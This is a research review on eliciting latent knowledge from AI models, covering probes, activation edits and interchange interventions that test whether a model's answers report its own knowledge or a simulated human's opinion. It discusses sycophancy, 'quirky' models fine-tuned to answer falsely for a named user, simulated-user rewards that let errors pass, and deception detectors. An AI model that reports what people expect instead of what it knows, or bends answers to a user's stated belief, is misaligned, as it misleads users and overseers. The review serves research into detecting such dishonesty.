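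Their other argument is stronger. In a physics engine, one representation of direction would serve many purposes, including detecting impossible events. Yet the directions in activation space that encode the ball's motion were nearly at right angles to those that separate possible from impossible events. Joseph and colleagues tested whether encoding motion and detecting impossible events still rely on the same machinery by suppressing attention between nearby parts of the video, only in the layers where both abilities emerge. As a control, they used ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in still images.

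| Local attention suppressed | Direction (*R*²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| In both, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

They conclude that both abilities depend on local attention, and the table supports this. The table also suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different kinds of local attention. Suppressing local attention in time reduced the detection of impossible events almost to chance but left direction largely readable. The combined suppression made direction almost unreadable but did less damage to detection. These results all measure what a probe can read from the network, so the experiment shows which parts of the network produce these quantities on average, but not whether the network uses them to fill in a video.

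The same limit applies to their attempts to steer the ball's direction by editing activations. Editing along a single probe direction left the decoded angle more than 80° from the target, while editing along all the dozens of directions they found brought it within half a degree.

A single edit was enough in Walrus, a large model trained on simulations of fluids and other physical systems. Unlike the video encoders, Walrus produces a forecast, so researchers can see how an edit changes its output. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and may roll up into vortices. They averaged the model's activations over flows with vortices, subtracted the average over smooth flows, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model made a forecast.

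Subtracting this vortex pattern made vortices disappear from the forecast. But Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, so the edit might have just set those changes to zero and left the smooth initial state in place. Fear and colleagues therefore added the pattern to smooth flows, and vortices formed. They used similar patterns to make the boundary between fluids more or less diffuse, and to make a vortex form earlier or later. They also report that patterns from shear flow can steer simulations of other physical systems.

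This shows that the edit can cause a vortex, but it doesn't show that Walrus uses the same pattern when it forecasts one without the edit. The contrast with the video models is also smaller than it sounds, because the "single direction" in shear flow has separate values for every location and time step, so it can contain a rough map of where vortices usually appear. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus disturbs the flow in a physically valid way and then simulates the consequences, or only makes the output look more like a vortex. The second is a real concern because they made the edits in the last block before the part of the model that produces the output. One could investigate this by passing an edited state to a conventional simulator and checking whether the vortex develops the same way.

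### Physics or a shortcut on a particular problem

The studies so far mostly concern what models represent or do across many inputs. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) instead tests whether a detail that should not matter affects a model's answer to an individual physics problem. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions that the laboratory has a floor area of 10 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36 J whether the floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but the probability it gives this answer falls by a factor of 2.8 between the smallest area and the largest.

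Their benchmark contains 155 families of four such prompts, which differ only in one detail. A computer algebra program solves the relevant equation and confirms that the detail cannot change the answer. If *y* is the correct answer, *x*₀ is the first prompt and *x*ⱼ is one of the other three, the family's sensitivity is

*S* = max over *j* of [log *P*(*y* | *x*₀) − log *P*(*y* | *x*ⱼ)].

A model that identified the relevant law and used only the quantities in it would have a sensitivity, *S*, of zero. Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if *S* is at least 0.5, meaning the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of about 1.65 or more. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive on 50.0% of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 22.9%. Irrelevant numbers had the largest effects when they nearly matched the answer. In a problem whose answer was 18 N, setting a wall's temperature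 to 18 °C lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.30.

This study comes closer than the others to a finding about a single prediction, because it compares the model's response to one problem with its response when only one detail changes. The comparison shows that the detail influenced the response, but not that the model took a shortcut instead of using physics. On the kinetic energy problem, Qwen may well have applied the right formula and become slightly less confident for some other reason. A sensitivity of zero doesn't prove that the model used physics either. A model could ignore the floor area and still choose its formula from the wording of the question, or answer as people with mistaken intuitions about motion would.

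In the most dramatic example, Qwen had to find the torque from a force of 20 N applied at 60° to a lever 0.4 m long, which is 0.4 × 20 × sin 60° = 6.928 N·m. The question also mentioned a separate wrench with a torque of 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. Changing the wrench's torque from 3.5 to 6.9 lowered the log-probability of the correct answer from −45.5 to −55.6. But a log-probability of −45.5 is already a probability of about one in 60 billion billion, so Qwen had almost no chance of giving that answer even before the change. Its actual answers were 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8. The last two are force times length, without the sine of the angle, which looks more like a misapplied formula than a copied distractor.

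In some families, the model needs the varying detail to answer correctly, so the detail is not a distractor. For example, the prompt gives a power as 200 W, 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW and asks for it in watts. The correct answer is always 200 W, but three of the four versions use a different unit from the one requested. Having to convert the unit can make a model less certain even if it relies on nothing irrelevant, so Mishra and colleagues report these families separately.

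They then tried to predict sensitivity from Qwen's activations before it began to answer. A linear probe at layer 18 achieved an AUROC of 0.760, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sensitive family higher than a randomly chosen stable one (0.5 is chance). This was not clearly better than the 0.727 achieved by a predictor that uses the model's uncertainty about its next token and needs much less computation. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer *correctly* did about as well, at 0.766, so these probes probably detect, in part, that a problem is hard. The sensitivity probe also gave high scores to problems that resembled sensitive ones but contained no near-matching number. It seems to detect the kinds of problem on which irrelevant details often matter, rather than whether a detail mattered in a given problem.

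To locate the effect, Mishra and colleagues disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They used 20 highly sensitive families in which the irrelevant number had the same units as the answer. Disabling four heads at layer 16 more than reversed the drop in log-probability, recovering 187% of it on average, and almost all of this recovery came from a single head. Random changes of the same size recovered 2%. Accuracy on other problems barely changed.

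The paper describes this as cancelling the sensitivity, but 187% is a large overshoot. A drop of 10 would become a rise of 8.7, so the irrelevant number would still affect the model's confidence almost as much as before, but in the opposite direction. The alternative figure of 97% doesn't show this because it counts every overshoot as exactly 100%. The heads clearly influence how the model responds to the irrelevant number, and on each of the 20 families, changing them had a larger effect than nearly all the random changes. The experiment does not identify the parts of the network that apply the formula for torque, or show that the model would rely on physics alone without these heads. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger model trained to reason.

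## What does a model use when it predicts what a person will think or do?

A person's actions depend on what they believe. Suppose a guard is watching the vault's camera feed after the thief has put up the photograph. The guard will not raise the alarm, because the guard believes the diamond is safe. To forecast this properly, a predictor has to represent the guard's belief, and an honest reporter has to use that representation when asked whether the alarm will go off. Finding a model of a person inside a network is therefore no evidence of a human simulator. A human simulator errs by using such a model to answer questions about the diamond.

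Both reporters answer "no" about the alarm and disagree only about the diamond. If a researcher could edit the guard's belief inside the network, the edit should change the translator's answer about the alarm but not its answer about the diamond. This test requires the network to keep what people believe separate from what is true. Researchers have used short stories to study whether language models do this.

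### Whose cup of coffee

Psychologists call the ability to infer other people's mental states theory of mind. In the classic Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker passes by answering that Sally will look in the basket. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes could decode different agents' beliefs from a language model's activations, and that changing these representations substantially changed the model's performance on such tasks. Their study did not establish how a model gets from the story to its answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process step by step in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 80 layers.

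Their stories follow a template. In one, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes an instruction to answer "unknown" if a character is unaware of something. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". The researchers propose that it reaches this answer as follows.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model labels characters and objects by order of appearance. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
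2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these two labels are present at the word "coffee", next to a label that marks coffee as the second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model also copies their labels to the last position of the prompt. Attention finds the word with matching labels and brings back "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

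Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks. In each, the model makes two copies of a label, places one beside information it may need, and later uses the other to find that information.

They tested this with interchange interventions on 80 stories at a time, all of which the model had answered correctly. For the last step, the donor story reverses the order of the two sentences and changes the drinks, so Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Replacing the activations at the last position with the donor's after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the word is already at that position. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap consistently changed the answer to "beer". Beer is not the correct answer in either story, but the donor's label at this stage is "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. This result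 is hard to explain unless those layers hold a pointer to a place in the story.

A second experiment swapped the labels in the story itself. The donor contained the same drinks, but its sentences were in reverse order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the donor, which gave each word the other's label without moving either word. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model tended to answer that Carla believed the cup contained beer.

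In the stories so far, neither character sees what the other does. When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model should answer "coffee" for Bob as well. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a story in which Bob can't see Carla and inserted activations from a story in which he can. Inserting them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Inserting them at the question and answer had the same effect after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither insertion changed the answer alone, but both together did. A lookback would produce this pattern because the two copies of a label have to match. The model could be using this lookback to retrieve the label of the character Bob observes, but that is less certain.

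The visibility experiment is the most relevant to ELK. Each container in the template is filled only once, so each character either knows what is in it or doesn't, and none has a false belief. "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What does the cup contain?", and the first four steps could be part of a general system for tracking which drink went where. Only the visibility sentence changes what a character believes without changing what is in the containers. In a stricter test, Carla would replace the beer with water, and the model would be asked both what Bob believes is in the bottle and what is really in it. Editing Bob's view of Carla should then change only the first answer. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, an existing collection of theory-of-mind stories. Their own stories also state outright who can see whom, whereas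 a reporter in the vault would have to work out what the human can see.

### The person asking

In a conversation, a language model can also represent the user. *The AI interviewer* cites evidence that these models have access to information about personality. Cao and colleagues used GPT-3's representations of names to predict how the public perceives the personalities of hundreds of public figures, and Peters and colleagues found that language models could infer users' scores on five standard personality traits from free-form chats. Both results concern what a model can extract, and they don't establish whether its answers to other questions depend on that information.

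To find out, a researcher would change the model's internal representation of the trait, leave the conversation as it is, and compare the answers. Whether the answer should change depends on the question. If the user seems to be a child, an explanation of gravity should become simpler. But whether 3 + 4 is 8 should not depend on who is asking, and a model that accepts the sum because the user seems confident is using its model of the user to answer an arithmetic question. The sycophancy experiment by Harris and colleagues changed a description of the evaluator in the prompt, so it shows that such dependence exists but not where in the network it arises.

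In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the user's next message. Some of the models first wrote down what the user was thinking about the last reply, along with a rating. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each token, and guessing among four equally likely tokens would give a perplexity of 4. Writing the thoughts and rating first lowered perplexity on the real messages from 4.05 to 3.65 in the smallest model and from 3.30 to 3.11 in the largest. Written thoughts about the user help with prediction, though part of the gain may come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the much stronger model that wrote the thoughts for the training data. The experiment also doesn't show what the models without these thoughts represent internally, because the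 thoughts are generated text.

Naous and colleagues restricted the thoughts to things a user could notice, such as wrong formatting, and excluded judgements that require knowledge users lack. They deliberately built a human simulator, which is the right design for predicting users, but they also use its ratings as the reward for training assistants. An assistant trained this way can get full reward for an answer containing an error that the simulated user overlooks. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback can reward dishonest answers in this situation.

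### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to predict individual choices. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on ordinary-language transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The training loss included only the tokens that recorded people's responses.

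The researchers then tested Centaur on participants they had left out of the training data. The average logarithmic loss on the choices people actually made was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for those choices. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

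Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. When magic carpets replaced the spaceships in an otherwise familiar game, Centaur scored 0.51 and the psychological model scored 0.61 (lower is better). In a game with three options instead of two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. The second comparison makes Centaur look better than it should, because the psychological model did only slightly better than random guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options.

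The spaceship game, known as the two-step task, is a more thorough test. A player picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other ship's. Suppose a ship takes the unusual route and the player finds treasure. A "model-free" player picks the same ship again because it led to treasure. A "model-based" player picks the other ship because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play by itself, feeding its choices back into the prompt. The simulated players, like the human ones, included both types and mixtures of the two. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines how to interpret such results, accepts that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour in this task.

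Critics argue that much of Centaur's success comes from patterns in the sequence of responses. People tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate, and a model can exploit this without understanding the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, reran Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four when they removed the instructions and left only the record of what happened in each round, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to output "J" every time. When they left only the choices, Centaur beat the psychological models on two tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also reports that Centaur outperforms the psychological models with no task in the prompt, and that it falls behind them in other tasks without the history of choices.

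The order to output "J" is the most striking of these tests but probably the least informative. Centaur predicts what a person did, and the prompt still contains that person's earlier choices, many of which were presumably not J. Those choices would indicate that the person was ignoring the order. A good predictor could therefore understand the order and still predict other choices, although Liu and Ding reason that a model that understood it would always choose J. Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the record still reveals much of the task. In a tree-planting task, for example, it includes each tree's leafiness and the points a player would have earned by accepting it.

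The test with only the choices is better, since there is no task left to infer. It shows that response habits carry a lot of predictive information and that Centaur can use them. A model that relies on these habits has learned something about human behaviour, but very little about how people reason through a task. Centaur evidently used more than habits when it had the full prompt, because its fit was significantly worse in all three altered conditions, on every task. Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur remains sensitive to context, and don't regard their results as refuting the general approach.

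A researcher could test whether Centaur used the last round's reward to predict a particular choice by changing that reward and keeping the sequence of choices the same. If the prediction shifts as a person's choice would, the reward mattered in that episode.

Other critics tested behaviour that Centaur was less likely to have learned to imitate. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) reports complaints that it recalls too many digits and reacts with superhuman speed. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found similar failures in other predictors of behaviour based on language models. Under new experimental conditions, some predicted the reverse of the true relationship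 between two quantities, although standard validation had not revealed a problem.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a more basic objection, which better predictions would not answer. It argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanisms and could in principle fit data from any domain. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a psychological theory, but it doesn't settle whether the trained network contains something like a mechanism. Researchers could investigate that with interchange interventions.

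### Forecasting what a group will do

Predicting the average effect of an experiment is a different task from predicting one person's next choice. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4 to respond as fictional participants with given traits, such as age, education and party, and estimated each effect by comparing the simulated responses across conditions.

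GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants in the study. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorised the results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects.

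Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true effect. The German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* that GPT-4 and people both overestimated the effects by a factor of about two. On a second collection of 15 very large studies, GPT-4's correlations were lower but comparable to those of expert forecasters.

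GPT-4's accurate averages don't show that it simulated individual minds, even though the method looks like such a simulation. It may have recognised what kind of message usually persuades people and shifted every fictional participant's response in that direction. Other findings are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, the model recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

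Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used the same experiments to ask whether a model's forecasts reflect a single underlying belief. For each pair of conditions, they put 16 different requests to a model, such as giving the probability that condition A would have the higher average, or accepting or refusing a bet on it. They assumed that one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

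logit *P*(yes) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ describe how the model handles that kind of decision. They inferred *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. Across this task and two others, it ranked the responses of the most capable models correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

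This is good evidence that capable models answer coherently, but a model that simulated a human would pass the same test. A model that always reported what a typical social scientist would expect could also base its probabilities and bets on a single number, the social scientist's degree of belief.

### Whose state a probe reads

When a network represents the beliefs and feelings of several people, it is hard to identify the model's own. A direction that tracks sadness, for example, could represent a state of the model, the mood of the assistant it is playing, the user's mood, or the mood of whichever character the text is about.

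*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. For wellbeing, they had each model answer neutral questions as if it were happy and then as if it were sad, and based the probe on the difference between the average activations. They chose the layer where the probe best separated texts written in a happy voice from texts written in a sad one. This procedure doesn't require the voice to be the model's own. A judge model confirmed that steering along the probes changed the tone of the models' answers, but we would also expect this from a direction that represents "the speaker here is happy".

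Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations. Steering along a probe moved the matching rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings do depend on the probe directions. But a rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. The ratings also changed little when the models were asked how the *user* seemed. They conclude that the ratings are not specific to the model's own state. The models may have been rating the mood of the conversation, which a user and an assistant often share. A conversation between a cheerful assistant and a miserable user would help to test this.

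Probes for belief have the same difficulty whenever the narrator, the characters and the model agree in the training texts. In the restaurant stories, the model also stored what a drink was separately from whose it was, so decoding "coffee" from the activations would not show who believes the drink is coffee. The labels also marked the order of appearance, so a probe trained on stories in which Bob always comes first might read the first character's belief instead of Bob's, and fail when Carla comes first.

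"The model's own belief" may not refer to a single thing either. Smolin and Wilder note that philosophers variously attribute beliefs to the underlying model, to one running conversation, or to a persona that the model adopts. When they let a model reason and then questioned separate continuations of the same reasoning, they found that its beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. A probe applied beforehand might therefore detect a different belief from the one the model used to answer.

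In the vault example, the network may also represent the beliefs of the human questioner and of the helpful assistant in whose voice the reporter answers. A probe for the assistant's beliefs could read a role that the network has learned to play, while the predictor's information about the theft is stored somewhere else. An experimenter could tell which of them the probe tracks by using an episode in which the questioner and the assistant believe different things and the truth differs from both.

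## How can one test whether an answer reports the model's own knowledge or a human's likely opinion?

When a network represents the truth and a human's belief as separate variables, a researcher can change one without changing the other. In the vault example, the researcher swaps in the world variable from an episode in which the diamond is gone, leaves the evidence variable unchanged, and checks whether the answer changes. The researcher then does the reverse. A direct translator's answer should follow the world variable, and a human simulator's should follow the evidence variable.

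The best starting point is an episode in which the model's knowledge and the human's likely opinion agree. Suppose the diamond is safe, the camera shows it, and the reporter answers "yes" to "Is the diamond still there?" The table gives the answers of four possible reporters after each swap.

| Reporter | World variable set to "gone" | Evidence variable set to "gone" | Both set to "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|
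| Direct translator | no | yes | no |
| Human simulator | yes | no | no |
| Answers "no" if either variable indicates a theft | no | no | no |
| Answers "no" only if both indicate a theft | yes | yes | no |

The reporter in the last row reports a theft only if the human would notice it anyway. Its answer depends on the world variable, but it is as useless as a human simulator when a theft is well hidden. As with the redundant pathways earlier, only the combined swap changes its answer. If the combined swap doesn't change a reporter's answer, the answer may come from a surface pattern, or the network may hold copies of the variables that the swap missed.

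### A ball leaving a curved tube

The same test works for questions where people see everything relevant and still draw the wrong conclusion. In 1980, psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed 47 students drawings of balls moving along curved paths and asked how each ball would move once nothing forced it to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball released from a string. In interviews, some said the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually wears off.

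Suppose a student who holds this view asks a model two questions about the spiral tube: "Where will the ball go?" and "What will most people in the 1980 study say?"

| Question | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Where will it go? | Straight, because that is the path the model predicts | Curved, because that is what the student expects |
| What will most people say? | Curved, because that is how the model expects people to answer | Probably curved, because the student expects others to agree |

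Only the first question separates the reporters here, but the second can too if the questioner is wrong about other people. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2022) gave a slightly modified version of the tube question to 214 university students who had been taught about forces, in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*. Curved paths were consistently rarer than in 1980, even though the researchers counted a path as curved if either of two coders thought it was. They don't know why, but better teaching is one possible reason. An instructor who relied on the old figures would expect too many curves. If asked what most of the class will say, a simulator of this instructor might answer "curved" when the model's own prediction is "straight".

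To find the two variables inside the network, a researcher needs situations where they vary independently. The last two situations in this table are invented.

| Situation | Actual path | What people tend to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Ball leaving a spiral tube | Straight | Curved, in about half of cases |
| Water leaving a spiral garden hose | Straight | Straight |
| Ball leaving a straight tube, with a magnet hidden under the table | Curved | Straight |
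| Ball leaving a spiral tube into a visible groove that continues the curve | Curved | Curved |

Psychologists have found that people correctly predict the path of water from a hose, so replacing the tube with a hose changes what people expect without changing the path. Adding the magnet changes the path without changing what people expect, provided that the prompt mentions the magnet but makes clear that the people watching don't know about it.

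In the spiral tube episode, the two variables start out in disagreement, so either swap makes them agree. Any reporter that answers correctly when they agree will then change its answer after exactly one of the swaps. This shows which variable prevailed, but the other may have had some influence. Probabilities can reveal it. As an invented example, let *w* be +1 if the model predicts a straight path and −1 if it predicts a curved one, let *b* do the same for the student's belief, and let the reporter's log-odds of answering "straight" be

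3*w* + *b*.

For the spiral tube, *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, so the log-odds are 2 and the probability of "straight" is 88%. Swapping the predicted path lowers the probability to 2%, while swapping the student's belief raises it to 98%. Only swapping the path changes the answer, but swapping the belief still shifts the log-odds a third as much.

### Two worlds with identical observations

One proposal in the 2022 ELK contest was to use the first half of this test in training. A human simulator gives the same answers for two worlds with the same predicted video, so training would reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example because they are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state.

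The Alignment Research Center answered with a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed. The reporter works out which worlds a human would consider possible after seeing the video, uses the seed to pick one, and describes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the human gives theft a 30% chance. The reporter then answers "stolen" for 30% of seeds. Given one world in which the diamond is safe and another in which it is stolen, the reporter's two answers differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, but in half of those cases both answers are wrong.

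This reporter depends on the predictor's state, so a test that only checks whether the answer changes would give it some credit. The test must also check the direction of the change. Setting the world variable to "gone" should turn "yes" into "no", never the reverse. To score this, researchers must know which of the two worlds contains the theft, which is possible for thefts they stage but not for thefts they can't detect.

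In another contest entry, Sam Marks suggests a way to do the second half of the test. A robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the second, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, except that a human watching the video can't see the screen go up in the tenth. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both, while a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

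Marks proposed to penalise such jumps in training. The Alignment Research Center objected that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the activations but describes a very different world. In that case, a translator's answers would jump too. The objection is weaker against using the sequence as a test, because researchers who film the attempts know how similar they are without having to judge from the activations.

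### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models that give false answers in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the mistake is to answer based only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

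The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts to predict the correct label, then applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could be detecting either. The two can differ on Bob's prompts, so applying the probe there can show which one it detects.

They scored a probe by the share of the gap it recovers between two reference probes, one fitted to the truth in Alice's contexts and the other to Bob's labels in his:

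recovered share = (AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the Bob reference) / (AUROC of the Alice reference − AUROC of the Bob reference).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on easy questions from Alice and tested it on hard questions from Bob, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with reference values of 0.53 and 0.87. This case matters most for ELK, where people can label only the easy questions.

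Probes in the middle layers tended to track the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. The last layer still contained the truth, since a probe trained there with correct labels for Bob's prompts could read it almost as well as for Alice's. A probe trained there on Alice's prompts alone had learned a different quantity that fitted the same labels. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well on the training distribution as it does at the best layer. Applying this rule requires no labels for untruthful answers, but it isn't guaranteed to pick a suitable layer in another model.

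Bob differs in several ways from the simulated human in ELK. For three of the datasets, the prompt asks whether *Bob thinks* that, for example, a city is the capital of its region. A model that gives Bob's mistaken opinion is answering that question honestly, just as a translator does when it predicts that people will draw a curve. The addition rule also requires the true sum, so the model has to compute the truth to make Bob's mistake. That requirement can't explain the results in general, because the negation rule doesn't have it and the best method still recovered 86% of the gap there on hard questions. The models seem to have kept working out the correct answer by default after fairly light fine-tuning.

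The quirky models may also not represent Bob's beliefs at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a conditioned response from deception that relies on a model of someone else's mind. In their example, a dog that whines to be let out to play, and keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, has probably just learned that whining opens doors. They think a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name is probably doing something similar. One could test the quirky models by adding to the prompt that Bob has just checked his sum on a calculator. The answer should become correct if the model is simulating Bob, and stay the same if his name alone triggers it.

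### Searching for knowledge without labels

The probes for Alice needed labels. A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", to remove the difference between the two words. It then looks for a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

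[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from always giving 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to give wrong answers too. This worked only on UnifiedQA, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without these questions and 83.8% with them, so the probe was evidently not just detecting the answer the model would give.

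However, the loss has a term for consistency but none for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. The probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, where *h* is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The property could be whether the model knows the answer to be "yes", whether most people would say "yes", or whether the question contains the letter q. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can read each of these properties from the activations, or that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments.

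In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added a randomly chosen opinion from "Alice" to each prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and two other unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then included the question "What do you think?", so the probes may also have detected what the model predicted the next speaker would say.

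Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once as Alice's view and once as the answer, so a feature that detects whether the two words match would produce the same result without representing anybody's beliefs. Paraphrasing Alice's view, for instance as "Alice loved it", could distinguish the two explanations.

Another of their experiments avoided the repeated word. The prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and therefore always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer for company texts. The two other methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

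Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a stricter consistency requirement would help, because a person's beliefs are also largely consistent. Someone who expects the ball to curve also denies that it will go straight. Representing the beliefs of many different groups is useful to a model trained on internet text, and any of those groups' beliefs could pass the test. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the same problem, noting that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

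In the quirky models, CCS probes trained on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers. But when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the data without labels, as its inventors had intended, it recovered 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, down from 54%.

### When the user suggests an answer

Studies of sycophancy test this by changing the user's stated belief in the prompt while keeping the facts the same. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, so agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The study presents each question with and without the user's opinion, and pairs each version with one answer that fits the opinion and one that contradicts it. It then compares activations across these versions to find a direction for the user's belief. *The Truthfulness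 Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) first asks a model a science or mathematics question neutrally, then adds a user who prefers either the model's own answer or a different one. It counts agreement with the user as deceptive only if the model contradicts its earlier answer.

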